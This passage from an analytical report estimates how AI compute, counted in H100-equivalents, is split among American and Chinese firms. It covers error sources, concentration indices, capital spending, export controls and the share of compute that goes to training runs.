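The shares of the largest American owners are probably right to within a few percentage points, but a published share for a Chinese firm could be too low by a factor of three or more. An error changes the shares only if it affects some firms' counts proportionally more than others, as when a single firm is miscounted.

### From counts to shares

Suppose analysts credit a firm with two million chips out of a national total of eight million, a share of 25%. The table shows what its true share would be if the counts were wrong in different ways.

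| The truth | Firm's chips | National total | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counts are right | 2 million | 8 million | 25% |
| The firm has a million more | 3 million | 9 million | 33% |
| The firm has a million fewer | 1 million | 7 million | 14% |
| The firm has a million that analysts assigned to its rivals | 3 million | 8 million | 37.5% |
| Every count is 50% too low | 4 million | 16 million | 25% |

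In the second and third rows, the error changes the total as well as the firm's count, which softens its effect on the share. If s is the estimated share, k is the firm's true count divided by its estimated count, and all other counts are right, then

True share = k × s ÷ (1 − s + k × s)

If a firm's true count is 1.5 times the estimate and the other firms' counts are correct, an estimated share of 3% should be 4.4%, and an estimated share of 60% should be 69%. The estimate is too low by almost a third for the small firm and by about an eighth for the large one.

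Many errors in the chip counts for Nvidia's customers are of the kind described in the fourth row. Analysts know Nvidia's total sales fairly well, so chips they wrongly leave out of one customer's count usually end up in another's.

Epoch AI warns that shared errors also make the published intervals easy to misread. If Nvidia sold between 8 and 12 million chips, a customer that bought 30% of them has 1.5 times as many as one that bought 20%, whatever the exact total. But their separate ranges, 2.4 to 3.6 million and 1.6 to 2.4 million, meet at 2.4 million, which wrongly suggests that the two customers could be tied.

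### Nvidia's prices and customers

An error in the estimated average price of Nvidia's chips affects the chip estimates for all its customers. Jensen Huang disclosed four million Hopper chips and $100 billion in revenue from them, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hoppers, which implies about $30,000 per chip. For the two main Blackwell models, Epoch AI uses price ranges of $33,000 to $42,000 and $38,000 to $49,000. In both cases, the lowest price implies nearly 30% more chips than the highest for the same revenue.

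Such errors cancel out fully only among firms with a similar mix of chips. Nvidia chips make up about two-thirds of the American stock but only a quarter of Google's. If every owner had 20% more Nvidia chips than Epoch AI estimates, Google's share of the American stock would fall from 29% to 27%, and Microsoft's would rise from 20% to 21%.

Discounts matter less. If Microsoft got a 10% discount and other hyperscalers got 5%, Microsoft would get about 6% more chips per dollar, which would add roughly one percentage point to its share.

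The division of sales among customers is a larger source of error. Epoch AI assigns Amazon about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. It mostly rules out 5% or less, because of reports of large Blackwell orders, and thinks 15% is unlikely, because that would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta. Nvidia sold about nine million H100-equivalents that year, so Amazon would have bought 0.45 million at the lower limit, giving it 13% of the American stock, and 1.35 million at the upper limit, giving it 18%.

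Resale through server makers adds an error that outsiders cannot measure. Even Nvidia has to estimate how much its indirect customers buy, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. If the four large cloud companies accounted for 45% or 55% of Nvidia's 2025 sales instead of about 50%, their combined stock would change by about 450,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.6% of the American stock.

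### Custom chips

Errors in estimates of custom chips do not cancel out, because each design belongs almost entirely to one owner. Epoch AI's past corrections suggest how large these errors can be. Without Epoch AI's 36% upward revision in January 2026, the current estimate of Google's TPU compute would be about 2.74 million H100-equivalents, and Google's share of the American stock would be 25% instead of 29%. Amazon's disclosure about Trainium2 lowered its estimated share, which would be 18% instead of 15% with the old chip count.

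Google has not published a comparable count of its TPUs. If the other firms' counts are right, Google's share ranges from 26% to 33% across the 90% interval for its stock of compute.

The chips that Epoch AI leaves out have smaller effects. Morgan Stanley forecast in February 2025 that factories would produce about 180,000 of Amazon's newer Trainium3 chips that year. If all of them reached Amazon and each equalled one H100, Amazon's share would rise by about one percentage point. Most of Meta's MTIA chips are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. If Meta had 500,000 of them and each equalled a fifth of an H100, its share would rise from 13.6% to 14.1%.

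### Delivery, retirement and double counting

Delays between delivery and use have little effect on the largest firms' shares but a larger effect on those of some smaller firms. Google has 29% of the American stock and Meta has 14%, whether one counts all delivered chips or only those running. Counting only running chips raises CoreWeave's share from 5% to 6.5% and SpaceX's from 3.3% to 4.6%.

SpaceX's share rises partly because the estimate of its stock leaves out most chips that were not yet running. If the second group of 110,000 Blackwells for Colossus 2 all arrived by the end of 2025, SpaceX owned about 832,000 H100-equivalents at that point, or 4.9% of the American stock.

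Estimates of running compute usually apply one typical delay to all chips, which can also make them inaccurate. In an extreme case from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost immediately. If a firm's stock grew from one million to three million chips during the year, about 1.67 million would be running at the end of it, consisting of one million that started almost immediately and 0.67 million that had finished their one-year wait. Applying a one-year delay to every chip would give only one million. In practice, overheating racks held up many Blackwell installations for months in early 2025, so firms that bought those racks early probably had more idle chips than others.

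Epoch AI does not subtract failed or retired chips from its totals, even though a chip probably lasts only three to six years. The omission barely affects current totals because most of the stock is new. Nvidia took in $11.3 billion from AI computing products in its fiscal year 2023, which roughly matches calendar 2022. If all of that revenue came from A100s at $10,000 each, Nvidia sold 1.1 million of them, or about 360,000 H100-equivalents. Even if owners had since scrapped every one, the world total would fall by less than 2%.

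Retirements could matter more for firms with older chips. The 10,000 A100s in Fire-Flyer 2 account for about 60% of the compute in the two clusters DeepSeek has described. Without them, DeepSeek's documented stock would fall from 5,200 to about 2,050 H100-equivalents.

Counting rented chips for both their owner and their user distorts firms' shares as well as the total. Counting OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute this way would make Microsoft appear to use 18% of the American compute in operation instead of 14%, and OpenAI 12% instead of 15%.

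Double counting can also lower the shares of firms that weren't involved in the rental or purchase, because it inflates the world total. When Epoch AI counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, the total was 5% too high. Google's own count was unaffected, but its share of the world's compute would have appeared as 24% instead of 25%.

The shares can also be wrong because they are out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about 40% of all the compute Google owned at the end of 2025. When the world stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, about 62% of it is less than a year old. If a firm's share of the new chips is five points below its share of the old stock, its share of the total falls by about three points in that year.

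### Secrecy

More accurate prices or delivery dates would do little to improve the estimated shares of Chinese firms, because most of their purchases are unknown. The estimate of the national total comes mainly from chip makers' output, while the counts for individual firms come from scattered reports about buyers. An unreported purchase is therefore included in the national total but missing from the firm's count, as in the fourth row of the invented example.

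ByteDance's share of the Chinese total is 3% if it owns only the chips that can be traced to it and 11% if it owns 200,000 H100-equivalents. Raising the Chinese total from 1.7 million to 2 million H100-equivalents lowers its share based on traced chips only from 3.5% to 3%.

The possible range is widest for Huawei. It made about 700,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips, so its share of the Chinese stock could in principle be anywhere from near zero to 38%. The upper limit is unrealistic because other firms use Ascends too, but a share of 10% or 15% would be consistent with the public data.

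Pilz and colleagues think Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their AI supercomputers, but they found no effect on their own coverage of China.

### The effect of numerical precision

Shares can change with the unit of measurement even when every chip count is right. In the March 2025 census by Pilz and colleagues, American systems total about 850,000 H100-equivalents, 7.7 times the Chinese total of about 110,000. Measured by 16-bit speed, the American total is only about 4.8 times the Chinese one.

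The census defines a system's performance as the advertised peak speed of all its chips at a given precision. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Some older chips have no 8-bit floating-point mode, the kind most useful for training. If the conversion uses their 16-bit speed instead, they lose half their value relative to an H100. The A100 shows the difference:

16-bit speed for both chips: 312 ÷ 989 = 0.32 H100-equivalents
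A100 at 16 bits, H100 at 8 bits: 312 ÷ 1,979 = 0.16
8-bit speed for both, including whole-number formats: 624 ÷ 1,979 = 0.32

Changing the unit multiplies the American lead by 7.7 ÷ 4.8, or about 1.6. A rule like the one in the second line would produce a gap of that size if Chinese systems contained more old chips. For example, if all the American capacity doubled at 8 bits but only a quarter of the Chinese capacity did, the lead would be multiplied by 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6. The actual mix may be different.

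Epoch AI's current rule includes whole-number formats, so the A100 avoids this penalty. Most recent chips are also about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and a doubling that all firms share cancels out. Switching between the two precisions would therefore change the American shares very little.

Chinese chips are harder to convert into H100 equivalents because their published specifications vary. Cambricon's main chip reportedly performs 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 345 trillion at 16 bits, so it equals 0.26 H100s at 8 bits but 0.35 at 16. Versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 100,000 of them could equal 28,000 to 40,000 H100s.

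### How far apart are separate estimates?

Comparing estimates gives a rough test of their accuracy. Some of the figures below are calculated from numbers given earlier. For Huawei, the brokerage Bernstein expected equal numbers of the Ascend 910B and the faster 910C in 2025, while SemiAnalysis expected mostly 910Cs. Their chip counts differ by only 15%, but the total computing power differs by 43%.

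| Quantity | First estimate | Second estimate | Higher ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's use, end of 2025 | 1.74 million, from power | 1.64 million, from spending | 1.1 |
| CoreWeave's running chips, end of 2025 | 781,000, from power and chip mix | 734,000, from compute per megawatt at Abilene | 1.1 |
| Google's share of Nvidia's revenue, 2024 | 5.6%, Bloomberg | 6.3%, Omdia (rescaled) | 1.1 |
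| OpenAI's use, end of 2024 | 384,000, from power | 506,000, from spending | 1.3 |
| Meta's stock, end of 2024 | 829,000, Epoch AI | 600,000, Meta's plan | 1.4 |
| Huawei's output, 2025 | 554,000, SemiAnalysis | 389,000, Bernstein | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's use, end of 2025 | 1.19 million, from power | 0.68 million, from spending relative to OpenAI's | 1.7 |
| Amazon's Trainium2 chips, around the end of 2025 | 2.5 million chips, Epoch AI's first estimate | 1.4 million chips, Amazon | 1.8 |
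| DeepSeek's stock, early 2025 | 28,000, SemiAnalysis | 5,200, clusters in its own papers | 5.4 |

Some of these disagreements have likely explanations. The lower figure for Anthropic assumes that the company paid the same price for compute as OpenAI. That figure is almost certainly too low, because Anthropic's Trainium chips alone probably came to 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. Meta's figure is a planned number rather than a count, and DeepSeek's papers may describe only some of its machines.

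The Trainium2 case shows that a more detailed method can be less accurate. Epoch AI's first estimate, based on particular sites, was 80% too high. Eleven months earlier, Morgan Stanley had forecast production of 1.1 million chips for 2025. Adding the roughly 300,000 chips from 2024 gives almost exactly Amazon's total.

Estimates can agree closely because they share inputs. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both credit Huawei with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs over two years, but since these round numbers are identical, one count was probably based on the other. Bloomberg's analysts also changed their own ranking of Nvidia's customers, from Google ahead of Amazon by 7% to 6% in August 2024 to Amazon ahead by 7.5% to 5.6% by January 2025.

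For Google DeepMind, sources disagree about how much of Google's compute it receives. SemiAnalysis estimated that training took about 40% of Google's compute, whereas Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind gets 46% for training and running its models combined. If both were right, only 6% of Google's compute would remain for running Gemini, which seems too little for a model used throughout Google's products. Epoch AI may have underestimated DeepMind's share, or SemiAnalysis may have overestimated training's share.

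### Which firms' shares are most reliable?

The list below ranks the owner shares from most to least reliable. The American ranges are rough and are mostly calculated as if other firms' counts were correct. This exaggerates the uncertainty for Microsoft and Meta, because part of the error in their counts affects all Nvidia's customers. Microsoft's range uses the error factor of 1.3 from its Nvidia estimate, and Oracle's uses an assumed factor of 1.4.

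| Owner | Share of its country's stock | Rough range | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 5% | 4.5–5.5% | Chips not yet installed |
| Google | 29% | 26–33% | Prices and models of TPUs |
| Meta | 14% | 11–16% | Share of Nvidia's and AMD's sales |
| SpaceX | 3% | 3–5% | Chips delivered but not running |
| Microsoft | 20% | 17–25% | Share of Nvidia's sales |
| Amazon | 15% | 12–18% | Nvidia purchases and newer Trainium chips |
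| Oracle | 6% | 4–8% | Few outside estimates |
| Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu | 3–5% each | Possibly above 10% for some | Unreported purchases |
| DeepSeek | 0.3–1.5% | Higher if it owns many Ascends | Disputed Nvidia chips |
| Huawei | No estimate | Near 0 to 38% | Ascends kept for its own use |

The estimate for CoreWeave is the most reliable because its disclosures are unusually full. Epoch AI's chip estimate also implies 2025 revenue of $4.93 billion, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. The estimate for SpaceX would rank near the top for reliability if only chips already running were counted.

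The order for user shares is different. The top of Epoch AI's 90% interval is 1.3 times the bottom for SpaceXAI, 1.8 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Anthropic, 2.5 for Google DeepMind and 2.7 for Meta Superintelligence Labs. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the two developers whose estimates Epoch AI describes as especially uncertain.

The disclosure that would narrow the estimates most differs by firm. If Google published its TPU count by model, the width of the interval for its whole stock would shrink from 1.6 million H100-equivalents to about 0.6 million, and its share of the American stock would lie between roughly 28% and 31%. If Google published the percentage of its compute that DeepMind receives, the ratio between the top and bottom of DeepMind's interval would fall from 2.5 to about 1.7. An exact count of Google's running chips would reduce that ratio only to 2.1. Anthropic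 could reduce its ratio from 2.0 to about 1.4 by confirming its power capacity.

A list of Nvidia's sales by final customer and chip model would improve the estimates for American owners more than any other document, because it would correct the figures for all five hyperscalers at once. Tracking data-centre sites is a partial substitute. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that its survey of 86 sites covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. But satellite images do not show who bought the chips inside a data centre.

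In China, a list of Huawei's customers would help most. It would identify the owners of about 650,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips and cut the unassigned share of the Chinese stock from 79% to about 44%. Most of the chips still unassigned would be smuggled Nvidia chips, whose buyers have little reason to identify themselves.

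## Is AI compute more concentrated in the United States or in China?

Ownership of AI compute is probably more concentrated in the United States than in China. The American HHI is about 1,750, equivalent to 5.7 equal-sized firms, while a reasonable guess for China is about 800, or 12 to 13 equal-sized firms. The ranking is uncertain because the Chinese figure depends on assumptions about chips that nobody has traced to an owner, which makes the plausible ranges for the two countries overlap. Data on who uses the compute are too weak to rank the countries. The difference in total compute is much clearer, since Google alone owned about 2.7 times as much at the end of 2025 as all Chinese firms had inside China.

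### American owners

The table squares each owner's share of an American stock of 17 million H100-equivalents.

| Owner | Stock, end of 2025 (millions) | Share | Squared share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 | 29.3% | 858 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 20.6% | 424 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 14.7% | 216 |
| Meta | 2.31 | 13.6% | 185 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.9% | 35 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 5.0% | 25 |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | 3.3% | 11 |
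| Tesla | 0.12 | 0.7% | less than 1 |
| Unlisted owners | 1.2 | 7.0% | 0–48 |
| Total | 17 | 100% | about 1,750–1,800 |

The top-firm share is 29% and the four-firm share is 78%. The unlisted owners hardly affect the index. They would add 48 points only if a single firm held all 1.2 million of their H100-equivalents, which would make it larger than CoreWeave, the largest neocloud. The true index is therefore probably near 1,750.

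Errors in the stocks matter more. The HHI is about 2,110 if Google's stock is at the top of its 90% interval and the unlisted owners hold as little as possible, and about 1,470 if Google's stock is at the bottom and the unlisted owners hold as much as possible. From the first case to the second, the top firm's share falls from 35% to 25%, the four-firm share falls from 84% to 73%, and the effective number of firms rises from 4.7 to 6.8. An error in Microsoft's stock has less effect, because a larger stock for Microsoft also reduces Google's share. The HHI for the American stock could therefore be above or below 1,800, the threshold for high concentration in merger guidelines.

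### American users

AI compute is less concentrated when chips are counted by user rather than by owner, because cloud companies rent so many to OpenAI and Anthropic. To compare the two measures fairly, both must count only running chips. About 12 million H100-equivalents are running, and the seven largest owners' shares of them give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 1,840.

The table shows the user index at two extremes because nobody knows how much of the remaining cloud capacity the cloud companies use themselves. In the low case, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave use none of their remaining chips, and their other customers are all small. Google is counted as using the half of its running compute that is outside its cloud business, plus the 35% of the cloud half that Epoch AI assigns to DeepMind. In the high case, each cloud company is counted as using everything it does not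 rent to OpenAI, Anthropic or another listed firm.

| User | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 19% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 15% | 15% |
| Meta | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic | 10% | 10% |
| SpaceX | 5% | 5% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 14% |
| Amazon | 0% | 8% |
| Oracle and CoreWeave together | 0% | 6% |
| Four-firm share | 58% | 68% |
| HHI | about 900 | about 1,490 |
| Effective number of firms | 11 | 6.7 |

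Even the high case is well below 1,840. Both cases use central estimates of how much each supplier rents to the labs, so the uncertainty is wider than the gap between them. But moving some of OpenAI's chips from one supplier to another changes the index much less than changing the guess about how much compute the cloud companies use for their own work.

### Chinese owners

Outsiders have traced only about a fifth of the 1.82 million H100-equivalents in China. If the rest belongs to many tiny owners, the traced holdings of Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, the telecom operators and DeepSeek give

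HHI = 5.2² + 4.6² + 3.3² + 3.1² + 2.2² + 1.5² = about 75

At the other extreme, if Alibaba owned every untraced chip, its share would be 85% and the HHI would be about 7,200. Neither extreme is believable, and a range from 75 to 7,200 is too wide to determine which country's compute is more concentrated.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes a SemiAnalysis survey of more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of that capacity and rents nearly all the space it uses. Companies that lease on this scale normally install their own servers, so ByteDance would still own the chips. However, the survey covers data centres of every kind, so ByteDance's share of AI chips may differ from its share of capacity. Other published estimates of Chinese capacity differ from one another by a factor of 15.

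The middle case below assumes the one-fifth figure is accurate. The other shares in the middle and high cases are guesses, chosen so that the four internet companies together hold no more than 52%, the share CAICT attributed to the whole internet industry in 2023.

| Case | Assumed shares | Top-firm share | Four-firm share | HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Traced chips only, the rest scattered | 5% | 16% | 75 | over 130 |
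| Middle | ByteDance 20%, Alibaba 12%, Tencent 10%, Huawei 10%, Baidu 5%, three telecom operators 3% each | 20% | 52% | about 800 | 12.6 |
| High | ByteDance 30%, Huawei 20%, Alibaba 10%, Tencent 8%, Baidu 4%, three telecom operators 5% each | 30% | 68% | about 1,560 | 6.4 |
| Ceiling | Alibaba owns every untraced chip | 85% | 96% | about 7,200 | 1.4 |

The high case falls inside the American range of 1,470 to 2,110, so the evidence does not rule out equal concentration. In that case, however, ByteDance would own about nine times as much compute as anyone has traced to it, and Huawei would have kept more than half of the Ascend chips it made. Everyone else would own only 13% of the stock, or about 240,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips alone total 452,000, so these large companies would have to own almost half of them, although the dealers who spoke to journalists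 described mostly small orders.

China's AI compute is therefore probably less concentrated by owner than that of the United States, but a single disclosure could change this conclusion. If one Chinese firm turned out to own 42% of China's stock, its share alone would add 1,764 points to China's concentration index, about as many as all the American owners combined add to the American index.

### Chinese users

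No comparable user index exists for China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far because, Epoch AI says, its researchers know the American industry better.

Adding the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese firms use abroad to the chips in China gives a rough estimate of the largest Chinese user's share. If ByteDance has a fifth of the domestic chips and uses a quarter of the compute abroad, its share of the total is 22%. If it uses half of the compute abroad, its share is 31%. If we instead count only the chips traced to ByteDance, plus a quarter of the compute abroad, its share is 11%. Google's share of American use is 19 to 26%, so either country's largest user could have the bigger share.

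Renting may also lower concentration in the United States but raise it in China. In the United States it moves compute away from the largest owners. Overseas rentals probably add to the share of ByteDance, which may already be China's largest owner. Chinese clouds also rent chips to smaller developers at home, which would lower China's index, but nobody has published how many chips they rent this way.

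### Single firms beside the whole Chinese stock

The concentration of AI compute within China has little effect on how its largest owner compares with the largest American owners. Even if one company owned every AI chip in China, it would still have less AI compute than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 unless stated |
|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million |
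| Amazon | about 2.5 million |
| Meta | 2.31 million |
| **All chips in China** | **1.82 million** |
| Oracle | just over 1 million |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 |
| SpaceX | 554,000 |
| ByteDance, if it owns a fifth of the Chinese stock | 364,000 |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 120,000 |
| Alibaba, traced chips | 95,000 |

Google has more AI compute than all of China, even if every part of ChinaTalk's estimate is at the top of its interval. The chips in China would then total 3.0 million H100-equivalents, while the bottom of Google's interval is 4.25 million. That higher total would put China above Amazon and Meta. Adding the compute that Chinese firms use abroad has a similar effect, since it raises the central estimate to 2.8 million.

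The largest Chinese owner of AI compute is probably closer in size to SpaceX or Tesla than to a hyperscaler. Alibaba, which has the most traced compute of any Chinese firm, has less than Tesla reported for training alone. ByteDance would match SpaceX only in the high case. Including the compute it uses abroad could bring ByteDance's total to between 620,000 and 880,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the same as CoreWeave's.

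Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. That is consistent with OpenAI's use of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting only the chips inside China. Counting Chinese firms' compute abroad as well, OpenAI had about 60% as much as the Chinese industry.

The gap is similar among large sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 largest AI data centres built or under construction in July 2026 were in China. Ranking by memory bandwidth would narrow the gap, because China has many H20s.

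### Capital

American owners' compute closely follows their capital spending, except at Google. At the end of 2025, Microsoft and Meta each owned about 32,000 H100-equivalents per billion dollars of that year's capital spending, Oracle owned about 29,000, and Google owned about 55,000. The figures for Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are similar partly because Epoch AI chose their shares of Nvidia's sales to fit a ratio of roughly 3:2:1 in their capital spending. Even so, a firm would probably need tens of billions of dollars a year to join the top four.

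Chinese firms have much less to spend than American ones. Everlyn and colleagues put the combined capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about an eighth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent. Even that was a large increase, since ChinaTalk, citing the magazine *Caijing*, had projected that the three Chinese companies would spend just over 130 billion yuan, or about $18 billion, in all of 2024. All three had negative free cash flow in the 2026 quarter, which suggests they can't keep raising their spending this fast without borrowing or drawing on their savings.

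ByteDance is the largest Chinese spender. Caixin Global (2026) reports that it budgeted 160 billion yuan, about $23 billion, for AI in 2026. In May, Feng (2026) reported that ByteDance had raised its planned capital spending for the year by at least 25%. If the increase applied to the same budget, ByteDance planned to spend at least $29 billion, about as much as CoreWeave and a seventh as much as Google.

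Lack of money therefore explains a good part of the difference in compute between the two countries' largest firms, but not all of it. Even if ByteDance owns a fifth of China's AI compute, Google has about 14 times as much as ByteDance.

### In-house chips

Google ranks first because of its TPUs, but they don't account for most of American concentration. Removing TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips from the American stock lowers the HHI from about 1,750 to 1,550 and the four-firm share from 78% to 70%. Microsoft then ranks first with 28%. This test probably overstates the effect of in-house chips, since Google would have bought more from Nvidia without TPUs. Epoch AI quotes an industry analyst who says Google already buys Nvidia chips in large numbers because it cannot get enough TPUs.

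Counting Meta's own MTIA chips would leave the HHI almost unchanged. TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips* reports that Meta deployed 1.5 million of them in 2024, the same as the number of TPUs Google deployed. If each counts as a fifth of an H100, Meta's share would rise only to about 15%.

T-Head chips make up about three-quarters of Alibaba's traced compute, the same proportion as TPUs in Google's compute. But T-Head chips are only 4% of China's stock of AI compute, while TPUs are 22% of the American stock.

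In-house chips may matter more in China from 2027. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) says that Alibaba is putting more emphasis on its chip unit, T-Head, and that ByteDance will invest more in its own processors. Tencent, which had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027, may move up to half of its Nvidia-related budget to Chinese suppliers. A shift to in-house chips could favour the largest firms, since few smaller ones can afford to design a chip. However, Chinese chip factories have limited capacity, and US restrictions keep Chinese designers from using the most advanced foreign factories.

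### Cloud customers

A cloud company can own far more chips than it needs for its own products. The gap between the American owner and user indices supports this explanation. But a company doesn't need a cloud business to become a large owner, since Meta became one of the four largest without one.

Chinese clouds have had fewer paying customers for AI. *ByteDance targets Alibaba with aggressive AI cloud expansion* (Gülen, 2026) cites IDC figures that give ByteDance nearly 13% of China's AI cloud revenue in the first half of 2025, or $390 million. The whole market was worth about $3 billion in those six months, while CoreWeave alone had revenue of $5.1 billion in all of 2025. Prices and definitions differ, but rental income evidently gave Chinese companies less reason to build up a stock of compute like Microsoft's or Amazon's.

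### Export controls

Export controls are the best-supported explanation for China's small holdings of AI compute. China is not as far behind in buildings or electricity. Everlyn and colleagues expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026, a little over twice their figure for China, where they describe high vacancy rates. By comparison, the United States had about nine times as much AI compute as China.

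Chinese firms also tried to buy more chips than they received. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first quarter of 2025. At about $12,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses for AMD's Chinese-market chip, $16 billion would buy 1.3 million chips. Only about 500,000 H20s could have reached China in 2025, judging from ChinaTalk's total for all years and the roughly one million Nvidia chips delivered in 2024.

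The controls also reduce how much compute each dollar buys. Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI* puts ByteDance's spending on Nvidia chips in 2025 at 85 billion yuan, or about $12 billion. An American firm buying Blackwell racks at $20,000 per H100-equivalent would have got about 600,000 H100-equivalents for that. Buying every H20 that reached China that year would have given ByteDance only 75,000, so much of the money must have gone on chips outside China or on something else. Domestic chips only partly fill the gap. Going by the comparison in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, matching one Blackwell takes about three of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.

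The export controls probably lower concentration in China, though this effect is harder to establish. The largest identified buyers of H20s were big internet companies, and an H20 counts for little when compute is measured in H100-equivalents. If all 1.5 million H20s had been H100s, Tencent's traced share of the Chinese stock would be 9% instead of 5%, and ByteDance's would be 8% instead of 3%.

A looser policy on Nvidia chips could raise Chinese concentration quickly. ByteDance planned to spend $14 billion on Nvidia's H200 in 2026, if the Chinese government allowed it. At 2025 prices, that would have bought 470,000 to 640,000 chips. Adding them to China's stock at the end of 2025 would have given ByteDance 23 to 28% of the total, close to Google's share of the American stock. City AM's *TikTok owner eyes $23bn AI spend amid Nvidia chip uncertainty* describes a much smaller trial order of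 about 20,000 chips.

### State and local building in China

State investment spreads Chinese compute among more owners, though perhaps only slightly. According to Everlyn and colleagues, the state telecom operators own a third of China's data-centre capacity, down from a majority in the 2010s. Outsiders have traced only about 3% of China's AI compute to these operators and to public computing centres. That figure is incomplete, but it doesn't suggest that public owners hold most of the chips.

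The index also depends on whether the three operators count as separate firms. If together they owned a third of the AI chips, split equally, they would add about 370 points as three firms but about 1,110 as a single state-owned group. Counting them separately is better for studying who runs the machines from day to day, while grouping them makes more sense for studying what the Chinese government could direct in an emergency.

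### What other published indices measure

Two published indices measure different things. Akimitsu's HHI of 1,410 for cloud infrastructure is equivalent to about seven equal firms, compared with 5.7 for American chip owners. Because it is based on cloud revenue, it includes ordinary storage and web hosting but not Meta's chips. It is useful for judging how much choice a cloud customer has. Akimitsu mainly compares stages of the supply chain and finds much higher concentration further up, with an HHI of 4,174 for the advanced memory that AI chips need and 8,100 for packaging.

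Cen and colleagues give the compute and hardware layer an index of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 540 on the scale used here and equivalent to about 18 firms of equal size. They count relationships between pairs of organisations, which a language model extracts from public documents. An agreement to rent 100 chips counts the same as one to rent 300,000. A company with many small partners can therefore outweigh one with a single very large customer, and chips that a company both owns and uses may not appear. The low figure means that many companies have documented ties in this layer, which is compatible with four of them owning most of the American chips.

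## How much of a firm's compute can one AI project use?

An AI project normally uses only a small part of its firm's compute. The firm also uses chips to serve cloud customers, run other products and run finished models for users, and experiments take most of what remains. A firm's share of a country's compute is therefore an upper limit on its leading project's share, unless the project also rents chips from other firms. The biggest training runs at the largest owners are likely to use far less than this limit.

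### From a firm's stock to a training run

The share of a national stock that goes to one training run is a product of several fractions:

Run's share = firm's share × part running × part for the AI lab × part for research and training × part for that run

The fractions in the middle differ greatly between firms. Epoch AI says hyperscalers rent out their chips, supply them to internal AI labs and use them to run products such as search and advertising, but it cannot rank these three uses by size. About half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, and about half of Meta's AI chips probably served recommendation systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older businesses like these that need compute.

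OpenAI's 2024 spending is the best-documented example of how a lab divides its compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute that year. Final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released, accounted for 9.6% of this. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's whole cloud bill for 2024 at $6.8 billion, so final training runs took about 7% of the bill, other research and development about two-thirds, and serving users about a quarter.

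Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the cost of its individual runs. Epoch AI estimated what it would have cost to train each model released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, and compared the sum with reported spending. Denain and Wu applied a similar method to two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. For each model, they calculated

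Cost = operations in the final run ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. The calculation assumes utilisation of 15 to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For the same model, the highest cost within these ranges is 4.7 times the lowest.

| Developer | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
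|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's true share may be below 12.3%, because its disclosed spending covers rented compute but not hardware it owns.

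These figures are shares of spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so they perform more operations per dollar. If final runs achieved 30% utilisation and everything else 15%, final runs that made up 10% of spending would perform about 18% of the operations.

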